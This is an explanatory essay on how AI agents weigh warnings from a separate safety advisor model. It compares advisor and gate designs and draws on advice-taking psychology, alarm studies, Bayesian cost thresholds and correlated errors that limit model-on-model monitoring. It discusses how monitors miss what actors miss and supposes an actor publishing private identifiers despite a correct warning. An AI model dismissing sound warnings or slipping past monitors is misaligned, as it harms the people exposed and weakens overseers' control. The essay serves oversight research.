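# How AI agents weigh advice from a safety advisor model

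## What is a safety advisor, and what does it mean to heed one?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as sending email, editing files, running commands or moving money. Some of these actions cause irreversible harm, so developers often have a second model review the agent's work. The *actor* is the agent that carries out the task and chooses each action. A *safety advisor* is a separate model that assesses the actor's planned or past actions and returns a warning, an all-clear or some guidance, which the actor may follow or ignore.

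How much a safety advisor helps depends on how often it is right and what the actor does with its advice. A correct warning doesn't help if the actor ignores it, and following a wrong one does damage.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the roles with a small example in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. An actor is asked to publish an aggregate report. The rules permit summary figures but forbid releasing personal identifiers, and the actor is about to publish a draft that still contains identifiers. A warning would be correct, and an all-clear or silence would be a *miss*. If someone had already removed the identifiers, the same warning would be a *false alarm*.

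### Three arrangements

The bluntest way to use a safety model is as a classifier that forces a refusal. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the version common in chatbots. The classifier reads the user's request and labels it either safe or as belonging to some category of risk. If the label is anything other than safe, the system returns a fixed refusal in place of the main model's answer. Some classifiers attach an explanation, but it doesn't change the refusal. Applied to the report, this means that the system refuses the request to publish and the identifiers stay in the draft. The actor takes no part in the decision, so it can neither heed nor ignore the safety model.

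Huang and colleagues object that such a classifier may pursue different aims from the company that deployed the main model, and will then refuse things the company allows. Their alternative is an advisor whose text enters the main model's context. The advisor produces a risk label *c* and an explanation *e*, the system places both in front of the user's request *x*, and the main model answers the longer prompt:

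new prompt = [risk = *c*; explanation = *e*] + *x*

In this design, the advice concerns what a user has asked for, and requests that the advisor considers plainly harmless go through unchanged. Zhao and colleagues set up the equivalent for planned actions. Their actor drafts an action and may send it to a model that forecasts the consequences. After reading the forecast, the actor can keep the action, change it, ask for another forecast or do something else entirely. In both designs the actor makes the final decision, so with the report, Zhao and colleagues' actor could read that the draft exposes private people and publish it anyway.

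The two setups differ in who starts the exchange. Huang and colleagues' main model receives advice without asking for it, while Zhao and colleagues' actor has to ask. An actor that never consults its advisor still sends out the identifiers, but it has not underrated a warning, since it received none. A low rate of harm prevented can therefore mean either that the actor ignored advice or that it never requested any, and an experimenter has to record which.

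A *gate* takes the final decision away from the actor by blocking any action the safety model doesn't approve. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the gate checks each candidate action before it runs. If the gate blocks the action, it sends feedback to the actor, which proposes a replacement. The gate then checks the replacement, and the cycle repeats until it approves an action or the attempts run out. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface, includes a similar mechanism. Its safety model receives the original instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. If the verdict is unrelated or unsafe, the agent gets a short reason and tries again from the same state.

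The gate decides which actions run, but the actor still writes the next proposal. After the gate blocks the unredacted report, the actor could remove the names, abandon publication, or resubmit the draft with a few sentences moved around. A block therefore also serves as advice, which the actor can use well or badly. We have to look at the actor's first revision after the block to see whether it took the advice. The final outcome doesn't reveal this, because the gate would have stopped a second unredacted draft too.

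The main reason to leave the final decision to the actor, even though a gate is harder to ignore, is false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent safety monitors, depending on the monitor, concerned runs that were safe. With a gate, each of these false alarms blocks legitimate work. An actor with discretion can open the draft, see that it contains no identifiers, and publish it. But it can also dismiss a correct warning, so whether discretion is worth allowing depends on how well the actor distinguishes false alarms from correct warnings.

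### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists have studied how people weigh advice for decades. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020. They define advice as any opinion or information that one person shares with another about a specific decision, so a bare number counts as well as an argued recommendation. In the typical laboratory study, a participant answers a numerical question, sees an anonymous peer's answer, and then revises their own. Psychologists call this set-up the judge-advisor system, in which the judge makes the decision and the advisor only contributes to it. Participants usually cannot decline to see the advice, so the experiment isolates what people do with advice once they have it.

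The three numbers (first estimate, advice, final estimate) yield a simple measure of how far the judge moved:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

In an example from Himmelstein and Budescu's *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (2022), a judge first estimates 150, an advisor suggests 163, and the judge settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 13 units toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it completely. Equivalently, the final estimate is a blend of 38% advice and 62% first estimate. On average, people move about a third of the way toward the advice.

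The weight measures how far the judge moved towards the advice, but not whether the judge was right to move that far. If the correct answer was 170, this judge moved too little, and if it was 140, the judge should not have moved towards the advisor at all. Researchers therefore compare the observed weight with a benchmark for how much weight the advice deserved, often an equal split between the two opinions.

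Language models can follow the same three steps. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) studies small models trained to advise larger ones. In one variant, the larger model attempts a task, the advisor comments on that attempt, and the larger model revises it. On one set of tasks, the advisor learned more effectively this way than when it advised from the task description alone, because it had an attempt to check.

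### Why the formula fails for actions

An actor with a report in hand either publishes it or doesn't, so it can't move partway towards the advice. If 1 stands for publishing and 0 for holding back, an actor that intends to publish (first = 1) and is warned against it (advice = 0) has a weight of advice of (final − 1)/(0 − 1). This equals 1 if the actor holds the report back and 0 if it publishes. An actor that was nearly certain to publish, almost stopped because of the warning, and then published anyway gets the same score as one on which the warning had no effect.

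The problem is worse when the advice matches the actor's first choice, because the formula then has no value. If the actor already meant to publish and the advisor gives an all-clear, the result is (1 − 1)/(1 − 1), or zero divided by zero. Yet a mistaken all-clear for the unredacted draft is about the most dangerous advice the actor could receive.

An advisor can also recommend changing an action. "Remove the identifiers first," for example, describes a third option besides publishing a draft and holding it back, and usually the best one. A measure of stopping should therefore count an actor as having stopped whenever it does not carry out the flagged action as proposed, whether it drops the task or repairs the draft. Whether the repaired draft is safe needs a separate check.

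### Two measures in place of one

What can replace the formula is a pair of comparisons over many cases. One takes actions that really are harmful and asks how much a warning raises the chance that the actor stops:

effect of a correct warning = P(stop | harmful, warning) − P(stop | harmful, no warning)

The other does the same for actions that are safe:

effect of a false alarm = P(stop | safe, warning) − P(stop | safe, no warning)

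The subtraction matters because an actor may notice the identifiers unaided, and the advisor should get no credit for that. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of people who receive recommendations from AI, uses similar logic. When participants had recorded a first decision that disagreed with the AI, the study counted how often they switched to the AI's recommendation, separately for correct and incorrect recommendations. When participants had not recorded a first decision, it compared people who saw the advice with a control group who did not. It then measured the shift relative to the share of the control group who disagreed with the AI, since only people who disagreed could switch.

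The comparison can be cleaner with software, because an experimenter can restore the actor to the same state and run it once with the warning and once without. Nobody can do this with a human participant. *AdviSD* (2026), a method for training advisors, does something close to this. It scores a recorded response from the actor with and without the advice in view, because a correction that looks sensible may not change what the actor does. Comparing separate runs also avoids asking the actor to commit to an answer before it sees the warning, which could matter if the actor shows *choice-supportive bias*, the tendency to stay with an answer because one has already given it.

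A hypothetical example shows why both numbers are needed. Two actors each handle 100 unredacted drafts and 100 clean ones, first without an advisor and then with a warning on every draft.

| Drafts on which the actor stops, out of 100 | Actor A | Actor B |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted, no warning | 20 | 20 |
| Unredacted, warning | 70 | 70 |
| Clean, no warning | 2 | 2 |
| Clean, warning | 12 | 52 |
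| **Effect of a correct warning** | **50 points** | **50 points** |
| **Effect of a false alarm** | **10 points** | **50 points** |

The two actors behave identically on the unredacted drafts. Actor A can somehow tell a good warning from a bad one, perhaps by searching the draft for names. Actor B responds the same way to both, and the table doesn't show why. It may be reacting only to the fact that a warning arrived, which would fall short of *faithful use of advice*, a change of action that depends on what the advice says. Or it may read the advice carefully but have no way to check it.

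A single compliance rate across all warnings ranks the two actors in the wrong order. Actor A stops on 82 of 200 warned drafts (41%) and Actor B on 122 (61%), so Actor B looks safer even though Actor A is. Studies of people have often relied on numbers of this kind. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the *agreement fraction*, or how often a person's decisions match the AI's advice, and the *switch fraction*, or how often a person who at first disagreed adopts it. Neither separates good advice from bad, so the study adds measures that do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of the field, excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching. It kept 22 papers from 729 search results.

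Overall accuracy rewards right decisions and penalises wrong ones, but it can also mislead, because it can rise when people simply agree more often with an adviser that is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that was right on exactly 75% of the listings. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, each with an explanation. The second group made more correct decisions (66.9% against 61.8%), mostly because they agreed with the AI more. They followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time against 67.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%), though the difference in overriding was too small to distinguish from chance. A participant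 who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%. Had the AI been right only half the time, and had both groups followed and overrode advice at the same rates, the second group would have scored 56.4% and the first 55.8%.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had already proposed measuring reliance along two dimensions for this reason. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the first as how often people who were initially wrong switched when the advice was right, and the second as how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the advice was wrong. For an actor that intends to publish, these measures closely resemble the two effects above.

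### Discounting, overweighting and overreliance

An actor is *discounting* when it moves less towards advice than the advice's reliability warrants. For actions, this means that correct warnings have too little effect. *Overweighting* is the opposite error, in which false alarms have too much effect. An actor can respond to false alarms without overweighting them. If it cannot inspect the draft and its advisor is right nine times in ten, it may well do best to stop at every warning, including the one in ten that is wrong. How much it should respond to a warning depends on the advisor's record and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The same actor can also make both errors, dismissing sound warnings about privacy while giving way to baseless ones about routine file edits, and an average over the two would make its responses look appropriate.

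An agent *over-relies* on an advisor when it follows advice, or takes comfort from an all-clear, without making the checks it would otherwise make. This definition is more useful for agents than the usual one, reported by Raees and Papangelis, on which people over-rely when they accept incorrect advice. Under the usual definition, a reasonable decision counts as a fault whenever a good advisor happens to be wrong. Suppose the actor normally searches a draft for names before publishing it, but skips the search after an all-clear. It has over-relied even when the all-clear is right. To detect this, an experimenter can apply the same subtraction to all-clears, measuring how much less often the actor runs its search after receiving one and how many more unredacted reports it publishes when the all-clear is a miss.

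## What do experiments on people show about taking advice?

In judge-advisor experiments, people usually give advice less weight than it deserves, a tendency psychologists call *egocentric discounting*. Himmelstein and Budescu report that the average weight is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3. Pooled results from 129 data sets give a higher figure, 0.39, which is still below an equal split (0.5). In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured the weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. Participants could tell good advice from poor, but discounted both. They also formed opinions of advisors quickly, and a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain.

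A later experiment in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) shows how large the effect is. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events from the past 300 years. They then saw each question again with their own answer and another student's, which a computer had drawn at random from a pool of 50, and gave a final answer. Each final answer with a smaller error than average earned a bonus of one shekel (about $0.30), so the students had a reason to use the advice well.

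One sample question asks when the Suez Canal opened. The participant's first answer is 1905 and the advisor's is 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so averaging the two answers would come within two years of the correct date. Moving 27% of the way toward the advisor's answer, the average in this experiment, would give 1885.

Of the 30 students, 28 gave the advice less than half the weight on average. They had little reason to favor their own first answers, which were off by about 56 years on average, compared with about 50 for the advisors' answers. Yaniv also calculated the weight that would have brought each final answer closest to the truth, and these weights averaged 0.44.

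Even discounted advice did a lot of good. The average error fell from 56.2 years to 44.8, a cut of 20%. If the students had given every piece of advice another 0.17 of weight, their errors would have shrunk by only a further 3 to 6%, too little to distinguish from chance. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the judge's and the advisor's errors are independent, equally large (with standard deviation σ) and centred on the truth. A final answer that gives the advice a weight of *w* then has a typical error of

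σ × √((1 − w)² + w²)

Ignoring the advice leaves the error at σ. Giving the advice a weight of 0.27 cuts the error to 0.78σ, and an equal split cuts it to 0.71σ, so moving about a quarter of the way toward the advice gives most of the benefit.

Averaging works well even when one person is clearly more accurate than the other. If the advisor's errors are *k* times as large as the judge's, an equal split has an error of σ√(1 + k²)/2, which is smaller than the judge's own error, σ, as long as *k* is below about 1.7. Someone who always averages would then beat someone who always picks the better of the two. *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (Soll and Larrick, 2009) compares choosing and averaging with a more general model, which accounts for how much the two people differ in accuracy, how likely the judge is to spot the better one, and how much their information overlaps. Averaging did better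 across a wide range of common conditions. Participants tended to choose one estimate or the other, and most would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

The weight people give to advice also depends on how far it is from their own view. In another of Yaniv's experiments, students who knew the dates well gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own answer and 0.17 to advice far from it. Less knowledgeable students gave advice a weight of roughly 0.5 at any distance. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave people two, four or eight opinions at once. People in effect dropped the opinions furthest from their own, though dropping those furthest from the group's consensus would have served them better.

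Very close advice can also have little effect. In Hütter and Ache's *Seeking advice* (2016), students estimating the calories in various dishes gave advice a weight of 0.05 when it nearly matched their first estimate and 0.17 when it was more distant. In a second experiment, participants could collect as many further opinions as they liked, and they collected more when the first one was far from their own (8.8 on average, against 7.3). A warning against an action the actor was about to take is about as distant as advice can be. Judging by how people behave, the actor might dismiss the warning or look for more evidence, and only looking for more evidence would help it catch its mistake.

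### Reject, adopt or compromise

An average weight of 0.3 suggests a person who edges towards every piece of advice, but many people don't behave like that. They often keep their first answer exactly, sometimes take the advisor's answer whole, and at other times settle somewhere between the two. Himmelstein and Budescu describe a model by Himmelstein that treats this as two steps. The judge first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. A judge who compromises then decides how far to move. The average weight is

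P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight when compromising

Very different habits can produce the same average. The table shows three hypothetical judges who can't tell when the advisor is more accurate than they are. The assumptions about errors are the same as before.

| | Declines | Adopts | Compromises | Average weight | Cut in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | never | never | always, moving 30% of the way | 0.30 | 24% |
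| Judge B | 40% of the time | 10% | 50%, moving 40% of the way | 0.30 | 14% |
| Judge C | 70% of the time | 30% | never | 0.30 | 0% |

Judge C gains nothing, because swapping one estimate for another that is equally good leaves the average error where it was.

Helmer, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied the model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. People most often compromised, and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full. But responses varied widely across studies and individuals, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

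The distinction matters for agents because an actor that can't repair a flagged action has to either reject the warning or follow it. It then behaves like Judge C and gains from advice only if it can tell which warnings to follow.

### Why people discount advice

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. Someone who answered 1905 can recall why, but sees only a number from the advisor. If this is right, people who know more about a subject should discount advice more, since they have more evidence to recall. The more knowledgeable half of Yaniv's students did discount it more, giving advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half. This is fairly weak support, because well-informed people also have less to gain from a random fellow student's advice, so they would be right to discount it more whatever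 the mechanism.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested Yaniv's account more directly by putting people under time pressure. If people discount advice because they recall their own reasons, they should discount it less when they have less time to recall them. Time pressure did not reduce discounting, which counts against the account.

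Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining the estimates of others, even though both groups had received identical feedback about the accuracy of past judgments. They concluded that neither Yaniv's explanation nor people's belief that they are better judges than everyone else was adequate. People seem more reluctant to change an estimate when it is their own. Choice-supportive bias would produce this pattern, although Yaniv doubted that commitment to a past answer could explain the results of his experiments.

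Discounting may also protect people from advisors who are careless or want to mislead them. Jaquiery explored this in *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* by simulating evolution. Each of 1,000 agents estimated a number, received another agent's estimate and blended the two, using a weight it had inherited. After 60 decisions, the more accurate agents were more likely to reproduce, and the simulation ran for 100 generations. When advice was honest and as accurate as the agent's own estimate, longer runs settled on weighting the two estimates equally. Discounting evolved when advisors occasionally gave misleading advice or when advice was a little less accurate than the agent's own estimate. It also evolved among honest, equally able agents who differed in how they expressed confidence.

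Jaquiery reports that misleading advice appeared less than 2% of the time even in the harshest version, so most agents never received any. I wouldn't expect an effect of the same size in people, though, because the bad advice was extreme and the agents couldn't tell that it was implausible.

People in experiments also gave advice less weight when they had reason to think the advisor might mislead them. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery gave participants two advisors for a task about dates. A computer generated both advisors' advice in the same way, but participants read that one would give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them. They rated the honesty of each piece of advice before giving a final answer. Even when they rated the advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the trusted advisor and 0.48 if it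 came from the suspect one. The sample was small (17 people, 15 of them in this comparison), but an earlier study of the same design had produced the same results. Watson and Morgan, in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information*, changed the incentives instead of the description. When two players competed, they could gain by giving dishonest advice, and advice had less influence.

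Suspicion clearly makes people discount advice more. It is less certain that suspicion explains discounting in ordinary experiments, where the advisors are fellow students guessing dates, with no motive to mislead anyone. Jaquiery argues that people bring a general wariness into the laboratory, which a few harmless trials don't remove. Trouche and colleagues favour a similar view, having found that none of the established explanations fitted their results. This view is plausible, but it explains much more about why wariness would be useful than about the mental process by which people set advice aside.

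### Advice from machines

*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to stake their pay on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen some of its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human.

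Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Participants moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the data with the two-step model and traced the difference to the first step. Both laypeople and experts were more likely to adopt an algorithm's answer outright, but how far people moved when they compromised did not explain the effect.

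These results conflict less than their names suggest, because Logg and colleagues mostly studied advice from algorithms whose errors participants had not seen, while Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people respond after seeing the errors. People may trust a machine readily at first and then quickly lose that trust, much as Yaniv and Kleinberger found with human advisors' reputations.

People can also like an advisor without being influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors. Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy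 and convincing than the human advisors. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

Participants received little AI advice they disagreed with, so this doesn't show that people ignore such advice. The AI affirmed what the participant meant to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and both almost never challenged participants outright. When advisors suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. A safety advisor is useful mainly when it objects, and we can't learn how people would treat objections from an experiment with hardly any. The experiment does show that high ratings for an advisor are poor evidence that it changes what people do.

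### Safety warnings and false alarms

The stakes are higher in prescribing drugs than in estimating dates, because the wrong drug can kill. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and unsuitable doses. Doctors can usually override these alerts, so the software advises doctors rather than blocking them. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed the evidence in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

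Clinicians often have good reason to override alerts. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 53%. The researchers judged about half of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate, ranging from 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function to 92% for alerts about allergies. An overall override rate doesn't separate appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones, and the single compliance rate for the actors with unredacted drafts had the same problem.

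False alarms also change how people respond to later warnings. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, had people work on a task while alarms of differing reliability went off. Most participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, so if 75% were true, they responded to about 75%. This is a poor policy if they can't tell which alarms are true. Responding to every alarm would be right 75% of the time, while responding to a random 75% of them would be right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) and would miss a quarter of the real emergencies.

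An alarm also gives information when it is silent. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, distinguishes *compliance*, acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, carrying on without extra checks when it doesn't. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. They had 32 students track a target while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance, but false alarms reduced both. After false alarms, people also trusted the aid less when it was silent, even though a system that warns too readily may well miss very little.

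An explicit all-clear can do harm in a different way. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* found that advice that agrees with a person's first opinion can make overconfidence worse. The harm may appear only later, when the person skips a check.

### What could carry over to a language model

The gain from combining two opinions is statistical, so it applies to software as much as to people. But it depends on their errors being different. An actor and an advisor built from the same model may miss the same problems, and then an all-clear from the advisor adds little to the actor's own judgement.

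Yaniv's explanation could apply almost literally to a language model, because the text the actor works from often includes its own reasoning, sometimes at length, while a warning may be a single line. If the model gives more weight to whichever side has more supporting text, it will discount short warnings, and an advisor that gives its reasons should have more influence. Experimenters can test this by deleting the actor's earlier reasoning and running the same decision again. They can also present the actor's own plan as someone else's, to see whether ownership matters as Soll and Mannes found it does for people.

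The effects of false alarms depend on memory. A doctor remembers last week's pointless alerts, but an actor that starts each task afresh does not. It can learn that its advisor raises too many alarms only during a long task, from saved notes or through training. Forgetting protects the actor from alert fatigue, but also keeps it from noticing that an advisor is unreliable. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) found that advice, particularly good advice, improved people's first estimates on later questions of the same kind. An actor with no memory between tasks would miss this benefit and need the same advice again each time.

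Other findings seem to depend on human motives. Harvey and Fischer (1997) found in *Taking advice* that even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help altogether. An AI agent doesn't get tired and has no colleague to offend or career to protect, but it may still reproduce this behaviour because language models learn from text written by people who have these concerns.

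It is harder to say whether people's wariness of advice carries over to AI agents. Language models did not evolve among rivals who might deceive them, but developers train agents to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages and emails. An agent trained this way might discount a genuine warning because it arrives in the middle of a task, as an attack would.

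## How much weight should an agent give to a warning?

An equal split can serve as a benchmark when an agent is estimating a number, but not when it must either take an action or drop it. In that case, the agent has to estimate how likely the action is to be harmful given the warning, then use that probability to weigh the consequences of going ahead against those of stopping.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the risk. Suppose that a share *p* of actions of some kind are harmful, and that the advisor flags a share *h* of the harmful ones and a share *f* of the safe ones. Then

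P(harmful | warning) = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose an actor publishes reports, and 2% of its drafts would do harm. Its advisor flags 90% of the harmful drafts and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 drafts, 200 are harmful, and the advisor flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 safe drafts. So 180 of the 670 warnings are correct, and a flagged draft has about a 27% chance of being harmful, up from 2% before the advisor reviewed it. Of the 9,330 drafts the advisor doesn't flag, 20 are harmful, or about 0.2%.

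Nearly three in four of these warnings are false, even though the advisor classifies about 95% of drafts correctly. Safe drafts are so common that a small error rate on them produces more warnings than all the harmful drafts together. Writing the rule in odds separates the advisor's contribution from the frequency of harm:

odds of harm after a warning = odds before × h / f

The odds that a draft is harmful are 1 to 49 before the warning, and *h*/*f* is 18, so the odds afterwards are 18 to 49, or a probability of about 27%. The same advisor's warnings would be right 95% of the time on a test set where half the drafts are harmful, because the starting odds there are even. If a developer gave the actor the 95% figure, the actor would overweight warnings in its ordinary work. Language models also depart from Bayes' rule in their own ways, which the next section describes.

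### Comparing the risk with the costs

Whether a 27% risk is a reason to stop depends on what stopping costs. Suppose the harm is *r* times as bad as losing the benefit of the action. If *P* is the risk, going ahead has an expected cost of P × r, and stopping has an expected cost of 1 − P, because stopping wastes the benefit only when the action was safe. The actor should stop when

P > 1 / (1 + r)

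If harm is ten times as bad as losing the benefit, the actor should stop when the probability of harm is above 1/11, or about 9%. It should therefore stop after a warning, when the probability is 27%, and go ahead after silence, when it is 0.2%.

Suppose the advisor flags 20% of safe drafts instead of 5%. It still catches 180 harmful drafts, but it also raises 1,960 false alarms, so a flagged draft has only about an 8% chance of being harmful. That is below the threshold, so an actor that knows nothing else about the draft does better to ignore the warning. With these figures, ignoring warnings becomes the better choice once the advisor flags more than about 18% of safe drafts.

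The table counts one lost benefit as a loss of 1. In its last row, the actor can check a draft at a loss of a tenth of the benefit of publishing it, and the check is always right.

| Policy over 10,000 drafts | Harmful drafts published | Safe drafts dropped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every warning | 200 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Stop at every warning (advisor flags 5% of safe drafts) | 20 | 490 | 690 |
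| Stop at every warning (advisor flags 20%) | 20 | 1,960 | 2,160 |
| Check every flagged draft (advisor flags 20%) | 20 | 0 | 414 |

Obeying the noisier advisor leads to a slightly greater loss than having no advisor. But if checking a draft takes little effort, the actor can still use the advisor's warnings to decide which drafts to check. Checking all 10,000 drafts would result in a total loss of 1,000, while checking only the flagged ones reduces it to 414.

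A high share of false alarms is therefore a poor reason by itself to disregard an advisor. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* uses fire alarms as an example. Most are false, but the harm from false alarms is small compared with the lives that fire alarms save. The article contrasts them with surveillance programs that search phone records and social networks for terrorist plots. The security expert Bruce Schneier roughly calculated that such a program would raise tens of millions of false alarms for each real threat it uncovered.

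Advice can affect the decision only if the threshold lies between the risk after a warning and the risk after silence. With the better advisor, those risks are 27% and 0.2%, so the harm has to be between about 3 and 470 times as bad as losing the benefit. If the harm is less serious than that, the actor should go ahead despite a warning. If it is more serious, the actor should stop even without a warning, which is one reason that some actions may need a gate.

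### Information that only one side has

The 2% starting risk applies to an actor that knows nothing about the particular draft. Suppose the actor first searches each draft for identifiers, and the search catches 80% of harmful drafts and never stops a safe one. Of the 200 harmful drafts, 40 get past the search. If the advisor still flags 90% of harmful drafts and 5% of safe ones, it raises 36 correct warnings and 490 false ones. A flagged draft that has passed the search therefore has about a 7% chance of being harmful, which is below the 9% threshold. The actor would be right to publish, although to an outside observer its decision would look the same as discounting.

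The answer changes if the advisor has information that the actor's search couldn't find. For example, the draft might contain case numbers but no names, and the advisor might have access to a registry that links those numbers to patients. A search for names wouldn't detect that danger, so the actor shouldn't count its clean result against the warning. The actor may also have information that the advisor lacks, for example that a colleague replaced the case numbers after the advisor read the draft.

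A warning without details doesn't let the actor tell whether its own search missed a problem or the advisor is looking at an old version. If the advisor adds that two case numbers match the registry, the actor can tell which is true.

### Errors that models share

The calculation for the actor that searches first assumed that the advisor catches 90% of harmful drafts whether or not the actor has already missed them. That fails if the two models tend to miss the same drafts. If the actor misses a share *a* of harmful drafts and the advisor a share *b*, the share that both miss is

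a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated. With *a* at 20% and *b* at 10%, unrelated errors mean that both models miss 2% of harmful drafts, or 4 of the 200.

Leading models' errors are substantially correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were right 91 to 93% of the time on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety-related comparisons, the correlation was 0.60.

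With a correlation of 0.56, both models in the report example would miss the same 17 or so of the 200 harmful drafts, instead of 4. The advisor would still catch 90% of all harmful drafts, but only 56% of those the actor missed, which are the ones where the actor needs its help. This is an illustration, since judging which response is better is a different task from spotting a harmful action, but it shows how an advisor with an excellent overall score can add much less than the score suggests.

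Choosing an advisor from another company may reduce shared errors, but the evidence is mixed. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier models from different providers were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of models that label products for online shops, found a clearer difference: the correlation was 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families.

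Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a much larger sample of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, regardless of company. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

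Shared errors also affect how an advisor rates an actor's work. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues found that judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one.

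Pairing a frontier model with a weaker one reduces the overlap in their errors. Hossain and colleagues measured an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight models. But the small models were right only 66% of the time on RewardBench, against 92% for the three frontier models from different companies. If these accuracies applied equally to harmful and safe drafts, and the actor missed 20% of harmful drafts, the small model would miss 41% of the drafts the actor missed and the frontier model would miss 38%. The frontier model's greater accuracy would barely help on those drafts. The small model would still be the worse advisor because it would flag a third of safe drafts.

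Adding more advisors helps less than it seems to. If *n* models have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

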